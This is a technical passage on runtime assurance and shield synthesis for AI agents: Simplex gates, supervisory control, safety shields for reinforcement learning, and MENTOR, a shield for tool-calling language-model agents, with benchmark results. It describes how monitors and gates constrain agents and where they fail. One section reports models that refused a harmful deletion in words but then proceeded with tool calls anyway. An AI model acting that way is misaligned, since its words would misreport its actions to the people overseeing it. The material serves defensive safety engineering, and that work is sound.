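| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, both systems were safe, but Black-Box Simplex made the aircraft deviate less from their direct flight paths. When there were 15 aircraft, they flew around each other as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed them to.

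In these simulations, the decision module used the same aircraft model as the test, so the results don't show what happens when the model is wrong. Computing time could also be a problem. The code simulated each aircraft about 55 times faster than real time. At that rate, checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, but the controllers made a new decision every two seconds. The stored plan would keep the aircraft safe during the delay, but it would take over from the advanced controller more often.

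### Ground collision avoidance and ASTM F3269

Since 2014, real F-16s have carried a related system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, in which the pilot is the untrusted controller. It continually predicts the path of an emergency recovery, a roll to wings level followed by a steep pull-up, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If the recovery is about to become impossible and the pilot hasn't reacted, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control.

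The system activates late by design. F-16 pilots often fly low on purpose, and they would have a reason to switch it off if it interrupted them unnecessarily. Its designers therefore ranked doing no harm and not impeding the pilot above preventing a collision. The US Air Force credits the system with saving several pilots, including some who had lost consciousness during hard turns. Users may likewise disable a gate for tool calls if it interrupts them constantly.

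ASTM F3269 is an industry standard for runtime assurance in aircraft. It describes how to use a function that is too complex to certify by conventional methods. The builder adds a safety monitor, one or more recovery functions and a switch that selects which function is in control. The monitor has to detect danger early enough for a recovery function to succeed. These trusted parts need assurance that matches the harm they prevent, while the complex function can have less. For an agent, this would mean putting the engineering effort into the gate, its records and its fallback, since nobody can certify the language model.

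### Deleted files and sent emails

A Simplex controller for the office assistant must identify the states it can recover from. For systems that move in discrete steps, Sha and colleagues divide the states into operational, hazardous and mishap states, where a mishap state involves damage. The *safety margin* is the smallest number of hazardous states the system can pass through before it reaches a mishap. A childproof cap on a medicine bottle adds one hazardous state, because someone has to push the cap down before it opens.

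If `delete_file` erases a file permanently, a single wrong call causes the mishap, so the margin is zero. If the tool moves the file to a bin, the margin is one, because the file is lost only when someone empties the bin. A separate snapshot (a saved copy of the folder) raises the margin to two. With a bin or snapshot, the assistant is still in the recoverable region after a wrong deletion, and the fallback is to restore the file.

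Snapshots usually expire, so the recoverable region also has a time limit. The fallback works only if

time to notice the error + time to restore the file < time until the snapshot expires.

The time left before the snapshot expires plays the same role as the rover's distance to the wall. If the snapshot lasts 30 days and an administrator reviews deletions every week, there is plenty of time to undo a mistake. If reviews happen every two months, some deletions will become permanent before anyone checks them. The gate can't delay the expiry, so it has to refuse a deletion if the snapshot would expire before the next review.

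The gate must also prevent the agent from damaging the fallback. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a database agent that needs to free up disk space. It finds the folder `/backups/active/`, misunderstands what "active" means and deletes the only current restore points. The database keeps working, and nothing appears wrong until a disk fails. For a gate that relies on restoration, deleting a snapshot is therefore more serious than deleting an ordinary file. The snapshots, like the gate's own records, should be outside the agent's reach.

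A sent email cannot be reversed in this way. If it contains personal data and goes to the wrong person, the next state is already a mishap. The switching condition then amounts to the privacy policy, which the gate has to check before the call runs. Designers can create a margin by holding each email in an outbox for ten minutes, during which the fallback can cancel it. But this only postpones the irreversible step, so any check has to finish within those ten minutes.

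Black-Box Simplex also suggests a way to handle larger changes. If the assistant wants to reorganise 200 files, the gate could ask it for an undo script, run the reorganisation and then the script on a copy of the folder, and allow the change only if every file returns to its original state. Because the gate tests the script, an untrusted model can write it. Tether already runs commands on a disposable layer of the file system, which could provide the copy. However, if a colleague edits a file after the reorganisation, the script might overwrite the edit. In Black-Box Simplex terms, the colleague is a disturbance, and the plan is safe only if it works for every edit the colleague could make. One solution would be to lock the folder until the review is over.

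### Stop, human, script or rollback

When the gate refuses a call, there are four main fallbacks for an agent, which have different weaknesses:

| Fallback | What it requires | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Waiting causes no harm | A task is half finished or a deadline is close |
| Ask a person | Someone qualified answers in time | The person is absent, overloaded or mistaken |
| Run a fixed script | The script is safe wherever it may start | The situation differs from what its author expected |
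| Roll back | An intact earlier version exists | The change has had effects outside the system |

Stopping is the easiest to verify, and it suffices for policies such as the spending cap. It becomes dangerous when the agent has begun something that needs a second step. If the assistant has moved half a database to a new server, stopping could leave both servers unusable.

A person can understand a situation that no rule covers, but nobody can verify a person the way they can verify a Simplex baseline controller. In one of Sha's examples, the untrusted component is a hospital patient who can press a button for more morphine, and the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A gate that relies on a person still needs one of the other fallbacks in case nobody answers, and some limits should hold even if the person says yes.

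A fixed script is the closest equivalent to a baseline controller. For example, if an update to a company's website fails, a script could put up a maintenance page, block new orders and notify the engineers. The script is short enough to test thoroughly, but its calls must also comply with the policy. A script that emails the administrator would break the office assistant's revocation policy if the user had just withdrawn access, so it should notify the administrator through a different channel.

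Rollback can preserve more of the user's work than a stop, but only for changes the system controls. Restoring a customer database doesn't retract confirmation emails that customers have already received, and it may make things worse if those emails refer to orders that no longer exist. A cautious gate would let the agent change the database freely while rollback is possible, then require a thorough check before the first email.

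If several agents work together, one agent's fallback can affect what another may safely do. Phan, Yang and colleagues studied this problem in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), using the example of a rover with separate controllers for planning and navigation. When the battery runs low, the planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last power station. This works only if the journey back takes no more energy than the journey out. The baseline navigation controller, unlike the advanced one, guarantees this, so the two components have to switch together, which Phan and colleagues call *coordinated switching*.

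In an office, one agent might make payments while another sends the confirmation emails. If a gate stops the email agent, it also has to stop the payment agent from starting new payments, because they would go unconfirmed. Two gates that each enforce only their own agent's rules could let those payments through.

### Proposals for agents in 2026

Several recent papers apply ideas from runtime assurance to language models. They differ in what they take from Simplex, and most provide a way to block an action but no verified controller to take over.

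In *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) propose a supervision layer that they compare to Simplex. They gave seven models four tasks, including a request to delete a patient's record "just for fun". Four models refused that request in words but then began using tools anyway. Some models also repeated the same call three or more times in a row, sometimes after they had computed the right answer. The proposed layer checks each call against the agent's earlier statements, keeps a record of what has actually happened, and ends the task if the agent contradicts itself or stops making progress.

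When Yu and colleagues replayed the recorded failures, the layer's detection code flagged every unsafe call before any data changed. This evidence is limited because the code came from the program that had scored the same experiments, there were few runs, and the models were from 2024 or earlier, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. More importantly for the comparison with Simplex, the layer can only end the task. It has no second controller that could complete the task or bring it to a safe state. Ending the task would be enough for the patient's record, where doing nothing is the right outcome.

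He and Yu also provide a veto, which stops a proposed change from being made, but they base it on the votes of several language models with different roles, such as security auditor and database administrator. On 500 invented changes to cloud systems, the share of unsafe changes that the system approved fell from 18.5% with a single model to 0.3%. Voting added a median delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. The result is encouraging, but the decision module is a group of models whose errors may coincide, so there is no proof like the one for Simplex.

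Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, test the advice that language models give to the operators of industrial plants. A model may correctly identify a fault and still recommend something that breaks a procedure or exceeds its authority. ADMITBench therefore evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis. An action has to pass five checks:

- The record of the proposed action is complete and valid.
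- The evidence is sound.
- The model has understood the hazard.
- The action follows the plant's procedures and is within the model's authority.
- A simulation predicts acceptable physical consequences.

If the action fails any of these, good performance on the others can't compensate. Holding, verifying and escalating to a person count as valid actions, and in one test case escalation is the only acceptable response. ADMITBench tests whether a model will choose a fallback by itself, but it runs offline, so it neither blocks actions nor takes over from the model. Misra and colleagues say that it is not a switching controller and does not inherit the formal guarantees of runtime assurance. Its two example plants are a chemical reactor and a distillation column, so it is unclear how well the method would transfer to other settings.

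Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, come closer to having a fallback. They argue that a safe agent needs three separate layers, because the information for each kind of check becomes available at a different time. In their example, a robot visits the residents of a care home:

- The *user layer* checks the plan against the instructions and rules before the robot observes its surroundings. It would reject a visit during rest hours.
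- The *operational layer* checks whether current conditions are among those for which the robot is certified. It would block a visit to a room that is closed for a medical procedure.
- The *functional layer* monitors the robot's movements. It would limit the force of its arm when it hands someone a glass of water.

Each layer has an *assume-guarantee contract*, under which it provides its guarantee with a certain probability if its assumptions hold. That guarantee becomes the assumption of the next layer. If conditions are unsuitable, the operational layer can restrict the plan or hand control to a person. The functional layer can correct a movement or bring the robot to a safe stop.

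The functional layer's corrections could serve as a verified fallback for a robot, because engineers can model its movements. An office assistant has no physical movements to correct, so it could only restrict the plan, ask a person or stop. The claim that three layers are necessary also seems too strong for an office assistant. When the assistant proposes a transfer, a single gate already has the amount, the payee and the day's total. Bensalem and colleagues would reply that any gate that checks all three kinds of safety already contains three layers, but that makes the claim more a definition of a layer than a limit on what one gate can do.

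Their guarantee is also weaker than that of Simplex. If the three layers provide their guarantees with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, then the probability that all of them hold is at least

p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2.

If each of the three layers works in 99% of runs, the agent is safe in at least 97% of runs. Bensalem and colleagues offer a second lower bound, which adds to the first the probability that each pair of layers fails together. As written, this bound is wrong. If all three layers fail together in 10% of runs and otherwise work, the agent is safe in 90% of runs, but the formula gives 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 + 3 × 0.1 = 1, or 100%. The error matters most when the layers share a language model, because they are then likely to fail together. The first bound still holds in that case.

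Nobody yet knows the probabilities for a real agent. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that these probabilities are hard to estimate, since each step depends on the previous ones and any change of model requires new measurements. Phan and colleagues had already combined assume-guarantee contracts with Simplex in 2017, using a rover in which each contract had a baseline controller that could fulfil it. Because they had a precise model of the rover, they were able to prove that it would neither hit a stationary obstacle nor run out of power.

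Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, keep the original Simplex structure, with a learned controller, a monitor and a verified safe controller that takes over when the monitor detects a problem. Language models help interpret the surroundings and write specifications, but they don't control the machine directly. The proposal is a research agenda for systems such as cars and drones, so it leaves open what a verified safe controller would be for an agent that sends emails and edits files.

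## Shield synthesis, from circuits to reinforcement learning

In a Simplex system, engineers must find the recoverable region and supply a controller that works inside it. If the system has finitely many states, a program can do both. Given a rule and a model of what the environment might do, the program finds the states from which the rule can still hold. It then produces a *shield*, which blocks every action that could lead out of those states. Control theorists worked out the main computation in the 1980s, and later researchers applied it to circuits and learning agents.

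### Supervisory control

Ramadge and Wonham introduced *supervisory control* in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). They treat a system as a source of events, such as a machine starting a job, finishing it or breaking down. A *supervisor* observes the events and can disable some of them, but not *uncontrollable* ones such as breakdowns. Basin and colleagues later divided events the same way for security monitors.

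Let L be the set of event sequences that can physically happen, and K the nonempty set that a rule allows, where every beginning of an allowed sequence is also allowed. As Ramadge and Wonham explain in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989), a supervisor can produce exactly the sequences in K if and only if

w ∈ K, u is uncontrollable and wu ∈ L ⇒ wu ∈ K.

In other words, no uncontrollable event can turn an allowed sequence into a forbidden one.

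If a rule fails this test, a supervisor can still enforce a stricter rule. There is always a single least strict choice, because if two sets of sequences pass the test, so does their union. A program finds it by removing every sequence that an uncontrollable event could turn into a violation or an already removed sequence, and repeating this until nothing changes. If automata with m and n states describe L and K, this takes at most mn rounds.

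The office assistant's three-minute deadline for confirming payments fails the test because clock ticks are uncontrollable. The least strict rule that a supervisor can enforce in its place forbids all payments.

Ramadge and Wonham illustrate the method with a cat and a mouse in a maze of five rooms, where each door admits only one of the animals. The supervisor can close every door except one of the cat's. It must prevent the animals from ever being in the same room and always leave both a way back to their starting rooms. The computed supervisor needs only two states. When both animals are in their starting rooms, either may leave. If the cat leaves, the supervisor shuts the mouse in its room. If the mouse leaves, the supervisor shuts the cat in and lets the mouse enter only rooms from which it can return.

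### A shield around a circuit

In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues applied a similar computation to hardware. A circuit may be too complex to verify even if only a few of its properties are critical. They attached a small circuit, the shield, which reads the main circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects any output that would break a critical property.

The main circuit must produce an output every clock cycle, so the shield can't halt it, as Schneider's monitors would, or hold an output back, as an edit automaton would. It must correct an error immediately, without information about what comes next. It should also change outputs only when necessary and as little as possible, because the circuit may have useful behaviour that the critical properties don't cover.

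Their example is a traffic light controller where a farm road crosses a highway. The lights must obey three rules:

- The two roads never have green together.
- Both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches.
- Green never passes from one road to the other without both being red in between.

Suppose the farm road has green and the controller wrongly gives the highway green too. The shield can turn either the highway's light or both lights red. It also has to track which lights may have been meant to be red, because this affects which later outputs count as errors. The shield of Bloem and colleagues keeps both possibilities open. If the controller then gives only the highway green, the shield doesn't count a second error, since both lights may have been meant to be red in the previous step. Turning both lights red is the better correction because either road is then allowed green in the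 next step, so the shield can go back to copying the controller.

A *k-stabilizing* shield may differ from the circuit for at most k consecutive steps after an error. The program tries k = 1 first and increases k until it finds a shield. For the traffic lights, it found one with k = 1 in a fraction of a second. If the circuit makes another error during the recovery steps, the shield still enforces the critical properties but no longer keeps its outputs close to the circuit's. Bloem and colleagues assume that errors are rare, which may not hold for an agent under attack. They also describe a variant that restarts the recovery period after each new error.

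### Turning a rule into a game

*Reinforcement learning* trains an agent by trial and error, rewarding good results. The agent can do harm while learning, and even a trained agent may choose a dangerous action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) places a shield between the agent and its environment.

One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. The agent opens and closes the inflow valve. When the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds to limit wear. The program computes the shield in five steps:

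1. It translates the rule into a *specification automaton*, whose states record what matters for the rule, such as how long ago the valve changed.
2. It takes an *abstraction* of the environment, a second automaton that describes how the water level may change after each action. The abstraction needs no probabilities, but it must allow everything the real tank can do.
3. It combines the two automata into a *safety game*. The environment chooses an observation, the shield's side chooses an action, and the two choices determine the next state. The environment wins if the play ever reaches an unsafe state.
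4. It computes the *winning region*, the set of states from which the shield's side can avoid unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.
5. It reads the shield off the winning region. In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions that keep the game inside the region.

For the fourth step, let W₀ be the set of safe states and let δ(g, l, a) be the state that follows g after observation l and action a. The program computes

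Wᵢ₊₁ = {g ∈ Wᵢ : for every l there is an a with δ(g, l, a) ∈ Wᵢ}

until two successive sets are equal. This must happen eventually, because each round either removes a state or ends the computation. The final set is the winning region W, a recoverable region that a program has computed from the rule and the abstraction.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The resulting shield enforces two limits that the rule doesn't state. It prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds and up to 6 litres could flow in. It also prevents the agent from closing the valve until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain out before the valve can open again.

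Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rule in every environment that fits the abstraction. They also prove that it blocks an action only if taking it would carry a nonzero chance of a violation in some environment that fits the abstraction, however carefully the agent acted afterwards. This argument depends on the rule being a safety property. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) point out that safety rules have a unique most permissive controller, while liveness rules generally don't.

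In one experiment, a neural-network agent had to learn to drive a simulated car clockwise around a block without hitting a wall. The shield's only input was which side of the car was within 60 pixels of a wall. This small abstraction was enough because avoiding walls doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its route. Computing the shield took two seconds. The agent learned faster with the shield and never crashed, while the unshielded agent was still crashing at the end of training.

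### Offering safe actions or correcting the chosen one

Alshiekh and colleagues describe two places to put the shield. A *preemptive* shield gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses. A *post-posed* shield lets the agent choose freely and replaces the action only if it is unsafe. Both use the same winning region.

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, so the agent must be able to use that list. A post-posed shield works even if the agent doesn't know about it. The basic version replaces an unsafe action with an arbitrary safe one, which may be a poor choice. If the agent instead submits a ranking of actions, the shield runs the highest-ranked safe one. In a test where a robot had to avoid a moving opponent, only the version that ranked three actions and received no penalty for unsafe choices found the best route.

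Neither kind of shield guarantees that the agent will behave safely without it, so the shield has to stay in place after training. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake. In most experiments, agents trained with a shield learned less safe policies than agents trained without one. An agent that never experiences the consequences of a dangerous action has less reason to avoid it, and penalising agents for blocked actions didn't solve the problem.

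For tool calls, a preemptive shield could list permitted tools and argument ranges, such as "`transfer` to Acme, up to $400", because arguments can vary without limit and the shield can't list every permitted call. Replacing a blocked call with an arbitrary permitted one would be risky, since an email to a different approved recipient may satisfy the privacy rule even though the user never asked for it. A designer should choose the substitute in advance or let the agent propose another call.

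The arguments of a corrected call must also be possible values. In *Shield Synthesis for Real*, Wu, Wang and colleagues found that a shield that handles only true-or-false facts can output a combination that no real values satisfy. In their car engine example, a fuel-mixture error may have to be below 0.02. A shield can correct that fact to "true" while leaving unchanged the fact that the error is not below 0.2, and no number satisfies both. Suppose the office assistant has already paid Acme $600, which leaves $400 under the cap, and now proposes to pay a $500 invoice in full. If the shield changes "within the cap" to true and keeps "pays the invoice in full", the transfer must be at most $400 and at least $500. Wu and colleagues prevent this by finding the impossible combinations beforehand and removing them from the game.

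### A payment hold that the bank may not cancel

Suppose the office assistant gets two more tools. `place_hold` reserves money in the company's account for a supplier, and `cancel_hold` asks the bank to release it. A new policy requires the assistant to cancel each hold within two calls of placing it. The bank may refuse any cancellation. To keep the game small, assume only one hold can be open at a time.

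| State | After `cancel_hold` | After any other call |
|---|---|---|
| No hold open | No hold open | Two calls left after `place_hold`, otherwise no hold open |
| Two calls left | No hold open or one call left | One call left |
| One call left | No hold open or deadline missed | Deadline missed |

Each entry with "or" depends on the bank's answer, which arrives only after the gate has allowed the call. If the gate refuses a call, it runs `stop` instead. `stop` also counts as a call, so the gate can't avoid the deadline by refusing everything.

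"Deadline missed" is the only unsafe state, so the computation starts with the other three:

1. In "one call left", the bank could refuse the cancellation, and every other call misses the deadline. No call is certain to be safe, so the program removes this state.
2. In "two calls left", the bank could again refuse the cancellation, and every other call uses up a call. Each option can lead to the state just removed, so the program removes this state as well.
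3. In "no hold open", the assistant can read files indefinitely without placing a hold. This state stays, and the computation ends.

The winning region contains only "no hold open". Because `place_hold` leads out of it, the shield blocks that call and allows everything else.

A gate that checks only whether the next call breaks the policy would allow `place_hold`, since the deadline is still two calls away. If the bank then refused the first cancellation, no safe call would remain. Agent-C would also allow the hold, because it requires only that some continuation complies, and the bank might accept the cancellation.

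The shield isn't transparent, because it blocks the hold even in runs where the bank would have accepted the cancellation. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof of minimal interference still applies, because it allows for the worst answers the bank could give. As with the payment that may never be confirmed, any gate must risk either blocking a hold that the bank would have cancelled or allowing one that it would not.

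The result changes if the assistant also has a tool, `ask_human`, that reaches a person who can always cancel the hold within one call. Calling `ask_human` in "one call left" always leads to "no hold open", so the program keeps "one call left". It then keeps "two calls left" too, because no call from there leads to an unsafe state. The winning region now contains all three safe states, and the shield allows `place_hold`. After placing a hold, the assistant may use the next call for something else. The shield restricts it only in "one call left", where it allows only `ask_human`.

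The policy and the bank are unchanged, but a reliable fallback has made a previously forbidden call safe. This depends on the person always being available. If they might be away from their desk, the model has to include that outcome, and the same computation forbids the hold again.

### Bounding the risk instead of excluding it

This shield blocks the same actions whether the bank refuses one cancellation in a million or half of them. A *probabilistic shield*, which Könighofer and colleagues credit to Jansen and colleagues, accounts for how likely a refusal is. For each action, it computes the lowest achievable probability of breaking the rule within the next k steps. It blocks the action if this probability exceeds that of the safest available action by too much.

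Suppose there is no person to ask, and the bank refuses each cancellation with probability 0.1, independently of its earlier answers. The risks over the next three calls are:

| State | Safest option | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| No hold open | Any call except `place_hold`: 0 | `place_hold`: 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 |
| Two calls left | `cancel_hold`: 0.01 | Any other call: 0.1 |
| One call left | `cancel_hold`: 0.1 | Any other call: 1 |

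If the shield allows risks up to 0.02 above that of the safest option, the assistant may place a hold but must start cancelling it at once. In "one call left", even the cancellation has a risk of 0.1. A fixed limit of 0.02 would block every call there, but a relative limit always allows at least the safest one. Könighofer and colleagues use a relative limit for this reason.

A violation takes three calls (the hold and two refused cancellations), so k = 2 would be too small. The computed risk of placing a hold would be zero, and the shield would allow the hold even if the bank refused every cancellation.

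The limit also applies to each decision, not to the whole run. If the assistant places 100 holds, each with a risk of 0.01, the probability of at least one missed deadline is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The 0.01 figure is also correct only if the refusals are independent. If the bank refuses because its system is down, it will probably refuse the next request too, and the real risk of placing a hold could be close to 0.1. A designer who can't estimate such probabilities may be better off with the worst-case shield and a dependable person.

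### The growing number of states

The hold game has four states, but an abstraction that tracks one true-or-false fact about each of 20 files has 2²⁰, or more than a million. Ramadge and Wonham had already noted that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. The method of Bloem and colleagues adds to this growth because it tracks sets of states that a correct output from the circuit might have led to, and the number of such sets also grows exponentially.

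Könighofer and colleagues reduce the computation by building the shield while the agent runs. Their program analyses only the states the agent could soon reach, and it starts before the agent has to decide. They can't guarantee that the analysis finishes in time, so the agent must be able to wait. Waiting is often easier for an office assistant than for a car, although the assistant may miss a deadline.

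A better choice of variables can help even more. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, study systems with continuous quantities, which a program usually divides into a grid of cells. One example is a bouncing ball that the controller must keep in motion by hitting it. A grid over position p and velocity v needs 520,000 cells, because both quantities change constantly as the ball moves. The ball's mechanical energy,

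E = mgp + ½mv²,

where m is its mass and g is gravity, stays constant between bounces and hits. With a grid over energy and velocity instead, 650 cells are enough, and the computing time falls from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The shield remains sound for the original system. The running totals for the office assistant's spending cap are a similar simplification.

Corsi and colleagues' approach may be more useful for an agent with many policies. They compute a small shield for each rule in advance and combine those that apply at the time. In robot navigation tests, this was up to five times faster than computing a new shield each time the robot discovered an obstacle.

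Shields can't always be combined by allowing only the actions they all permit, because there may be none. Suppose `ask_human` works by sending an email, and the user revokes email access while a hold has one call left. The hold shield then allows only `ask_human`, which the revocation policy forbids. Corsi and colleagues' program removes such dead ends and then any states from which the agent could be forced into one. Here, it would forbid the hold from the start unless the person could be reached another way.

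### Outcomes missing from the abstraction

All these guarantees require the abstraction to include everything the environment can do. Suppose a developer leaves out the possibility that the bank refuses a cancellation. In the resulting game, `cancel_hold` always works, so the shield lets the assistant place a hold and leave the cancellation until the last call. If the bank then refuses, the assistant misses the deadline even though the shield worked as designed.

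In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the shield's side automatically wins the game once the environment does something that the abstraction rules out. Without this rule, impossible events would make the shield too strict. But if the abstraction wrongly rules out an event, the shield may allow every action after that event occurs. The proof therefore guarantees only that no violation comes before the first such event. In the example, the refusal and the missed deadline come at the same moment.

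A gate can detect a result that its abstraction doesn't allow. A designer could have it alert a person and block everything except a short list of harmless calls until someone has corrected the model. This check doesn't help if the observation is wrong. If the bank's software reports a successful cancellation but leaves the hold in place, the shield moves to its "no hold open" state without detecting the mistake.

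Adding an outcome that never happens is less serious because it can only make the shield stricter. A cautious developer would therefore model every tool as able to fail, time out or do only part of its job, but the hold example shows how quickly this can forbid useful calls. Waga, Castellano and colleagues instead learn the model from the agent's experience in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022). This reduces accidents during training but can't rule out outcomes the agent has never encountered. The problem is harder for shields around language-model agents, such as MENTOR, because no equations describe the agents' surroundings.

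## MENTOR, a synthesized shield for tool-calling agents

The rules for the water tank and the payment hold were short enough for a person to turn into a game by hand, but company procedures usually come as manuals, which can be dozens of pages long. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to translate a manual into formulas, then computes a shield from them. The shield blocks calls that break the procedure and suggests calls that would move the task forward.

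### From a travel manual to formulas

In the main example, an agent books business travel. The user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and gives no urgent reason for it. Three requirements matter here:

- The agent checks the distance before it books anything.
- The agent books the trip that the user requested.
- The agent books business class on a flight of under six hours only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available.

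Three language-model agents translate the manual, working in a loop. Requirements about the order of events become temporal formulas. With O for "now or at some earlier step", the first requirement is

G(book(x, y) → O check_distance(x, y))

for every route from x to y. The second is F booked(x, y), where `booked` becomes true only when a booking succeeds, so a failed attempt leaves the duty open. If the manual lets the agent skip the booking under some condition r, the formula has to include it, as in F(booked(x, y) ∨ r).

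The third requirement concerns a call's arguments, so it becomes a constraint on the call:

class ≠ business ∨ business_allowed(x, y).

MENTOR works out `business_allowed` from the trace. It also stores the manual's original sentence with each rule so it can quote that sentence to the agent later.

The formulas need structured facts, but the user's request and some tool results are ordinary prose, so another language model, the *labeler*, converts them. It turns the request into the record `request_travel(Toronto, Chicago, class=business, urgent=false)`. It gives each prose result at most one label from a short list. In the example, it labels the answer to the distance check "at least 500 km".

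MENTOR tracks each route separately and ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces when it compares place names. Unless a rule converts one to the other, "Toronto" and the airport code "YYZ" would count as different places, so a distance check under one name wouldn't permit a booking under the other.

### Unsafe calls and progressing calls

MENTOR turns the temporal formulas into a game against the environment, as in the payment-hold example. Blocking unsafe calls doesn't guarantee that the flight gets booked, because an agent could check the distance forever without making a forbidden booking.

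Because liveness rules generally have no single most permissive controller, MENTOR uses a *strategy template*, which describes many winning strategies at once. It has three parts:

- *Unsafe* actions, which the agent must never take.
- *Co-live* actions, which the agent may take only finitely often.
- *Live groups* of actions. If the run keeps returning to states where a group is available, the agent must keep taking actions from that group.

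Anand, Nayak and Schmuck (2023), in *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games*, proved that their algorithm produces a winning template, which means that every strategy that follows the template wins the game. MENTOR uses the template to mark calls as unsafe or progressing:

| Situation | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| Distance not yet checked | `book_train`, `book_flight`, `done` | `check_distance` |
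| Distance at least 500 km | `done` | `book_flight` |

In the second situation, the agent may check the distance again, but this doesn't count as progress.

The office assistant could always call `stop`, but MENTOR refuses `done`, the call that ends the task, while a duty is open. "The agent does not finish with an open duty" is a safety property, so a gate can enforce it, but the agent can still waste calls until it reaches a limit. In one set of tests, agents could make 40 calls, and MENTOR stopped refusing `done` after 25, even if the flight was still unbooked.

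The Z3 solver checks the call's arguments against a constraint. If the agent proposes a business-class flight to Chicago, the arguments violate the constraint and MENTOR blocks the call. MENTOR then uses the solver to find values that satisfy the constraint and suggests the same flight in economy.

The argument check covers only the proposed call, so it could let the agent reach a dead end. Suppose a trip needs a flight and a hotel that together may cost at most $1,000. A $950 flight passes the check, but the agent may then find no hotel for $50. To prevent this, the formulas would have to represent the remaining budget as facts in the game, such as "enough left for a hotel".

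### Advice in text or changes to token probabilities

MENTOR can deliver its verdict in two ways. The *prompt shield* puts text into the tool result. For example, if the agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, the train tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the rule from the manual and the exact `check_distance` call to make first. After a permitted call, MENTOR adds a reminder of any open duties and suggests a call that makes progress.

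This works only if the agent follows the advice. In one test, an agent running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, had to treat a patient with low magnesium. It tried to give the patient milk without checking the inventory, and the prompt shield told it to check first. The agent made other calls, then tried again to give the milk, but never checked the inventory, so the patient remained untreated.

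The *token shield* changes the probabilities from which the model draws each token of a tool call. It adapts a method from Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow the STARs*, which adds liveness rules to a robot's learned policy. If p is the original probability of a token, its new weight is

- 0 if the token can lead only to unsafe tool names or completes an unsafe argument value,
- p + ηb if the token continues a progressing call,
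- p otherwise.

MENTOR then rescales the weights so that they add up to one. The counter b starts at 1 and rises at each step where the agent doesn't make the progressing call. The experiments used η = 0.5.

Suppose the distance is known, and the model gives probability 0.7 to checking it again, 0.1 to booking a flight and 0.2 to all other permitted actions. The boost raises the weight of booking a flight from 0.1 to 0.6, so its probability becomes 0.6/1.5, or 40%. If the agent checks the distance anyway and the model's original probabilities stay the same, the boosted probability of booking a flight rises to 55% at the next step and 64% at the one after.

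The robot method also removes any action whose probability falls below a threshold, so a progressing action eventually becomes certain. Anand and colleagues proved that the resulting policy follows the template and therefore satisfies the liveness rules too. MENTOR's formula has no such threshold, so the boost only makes progress more likely.

The token shield restricts each argument separately, so the complete call also needs a final check. Suppose the office assistant may still send up to $400 to Acme today and up to $1,000 to another supplier. "Acme" and "$900" are each acceptable in some transfer, but not together. MENTOR runs every complete call through the evaluator that the prompt shield uses. With the token shield, the Llama agent checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

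### Results on MANTRA and AgentOrca

MENTOR's main results came from two benchmarks. For *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write tasks from procedural manuals, along with checks that a program can apply to the agent's trace. The model separately wrote a formal description of the procedure, and a solver searched for traces on which the checks and the description disagreed. A repair loop then revised them, and a person stepped in only if it failed. MENTOR's tests used 191 tasks from four MANTRA domains and 90 banking and healthcare tasks from AgentOrca, the benchmark in *SOPBench* (2025).

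Each agent attempted each task five times, and a task counted only if all five runs succeeded. This is a demanding measure. An agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs would pass all five only 59% of the time. With the prompt shield, the results included:

| Agent | Tasks | No shield | Prompt shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | AgentOrca, healthcare | 23% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | AgentOrca, healthcare | 87% | 92% |
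| GPT-5.4 mini | MANTRA, operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | MANTRA, retail | 21% | 40% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MANTRA, operations | 64% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MANTRA, retail | 23% | 26% |

The standard errors are 4 to 7 percentage points. The gain for Qwen3 on healthcare is far larger, but the gain for Haiku on retail is two more tasks out of 57 and could be chance. The proprietary models tested were small, so the results don't show how much a frontier model would benefit.

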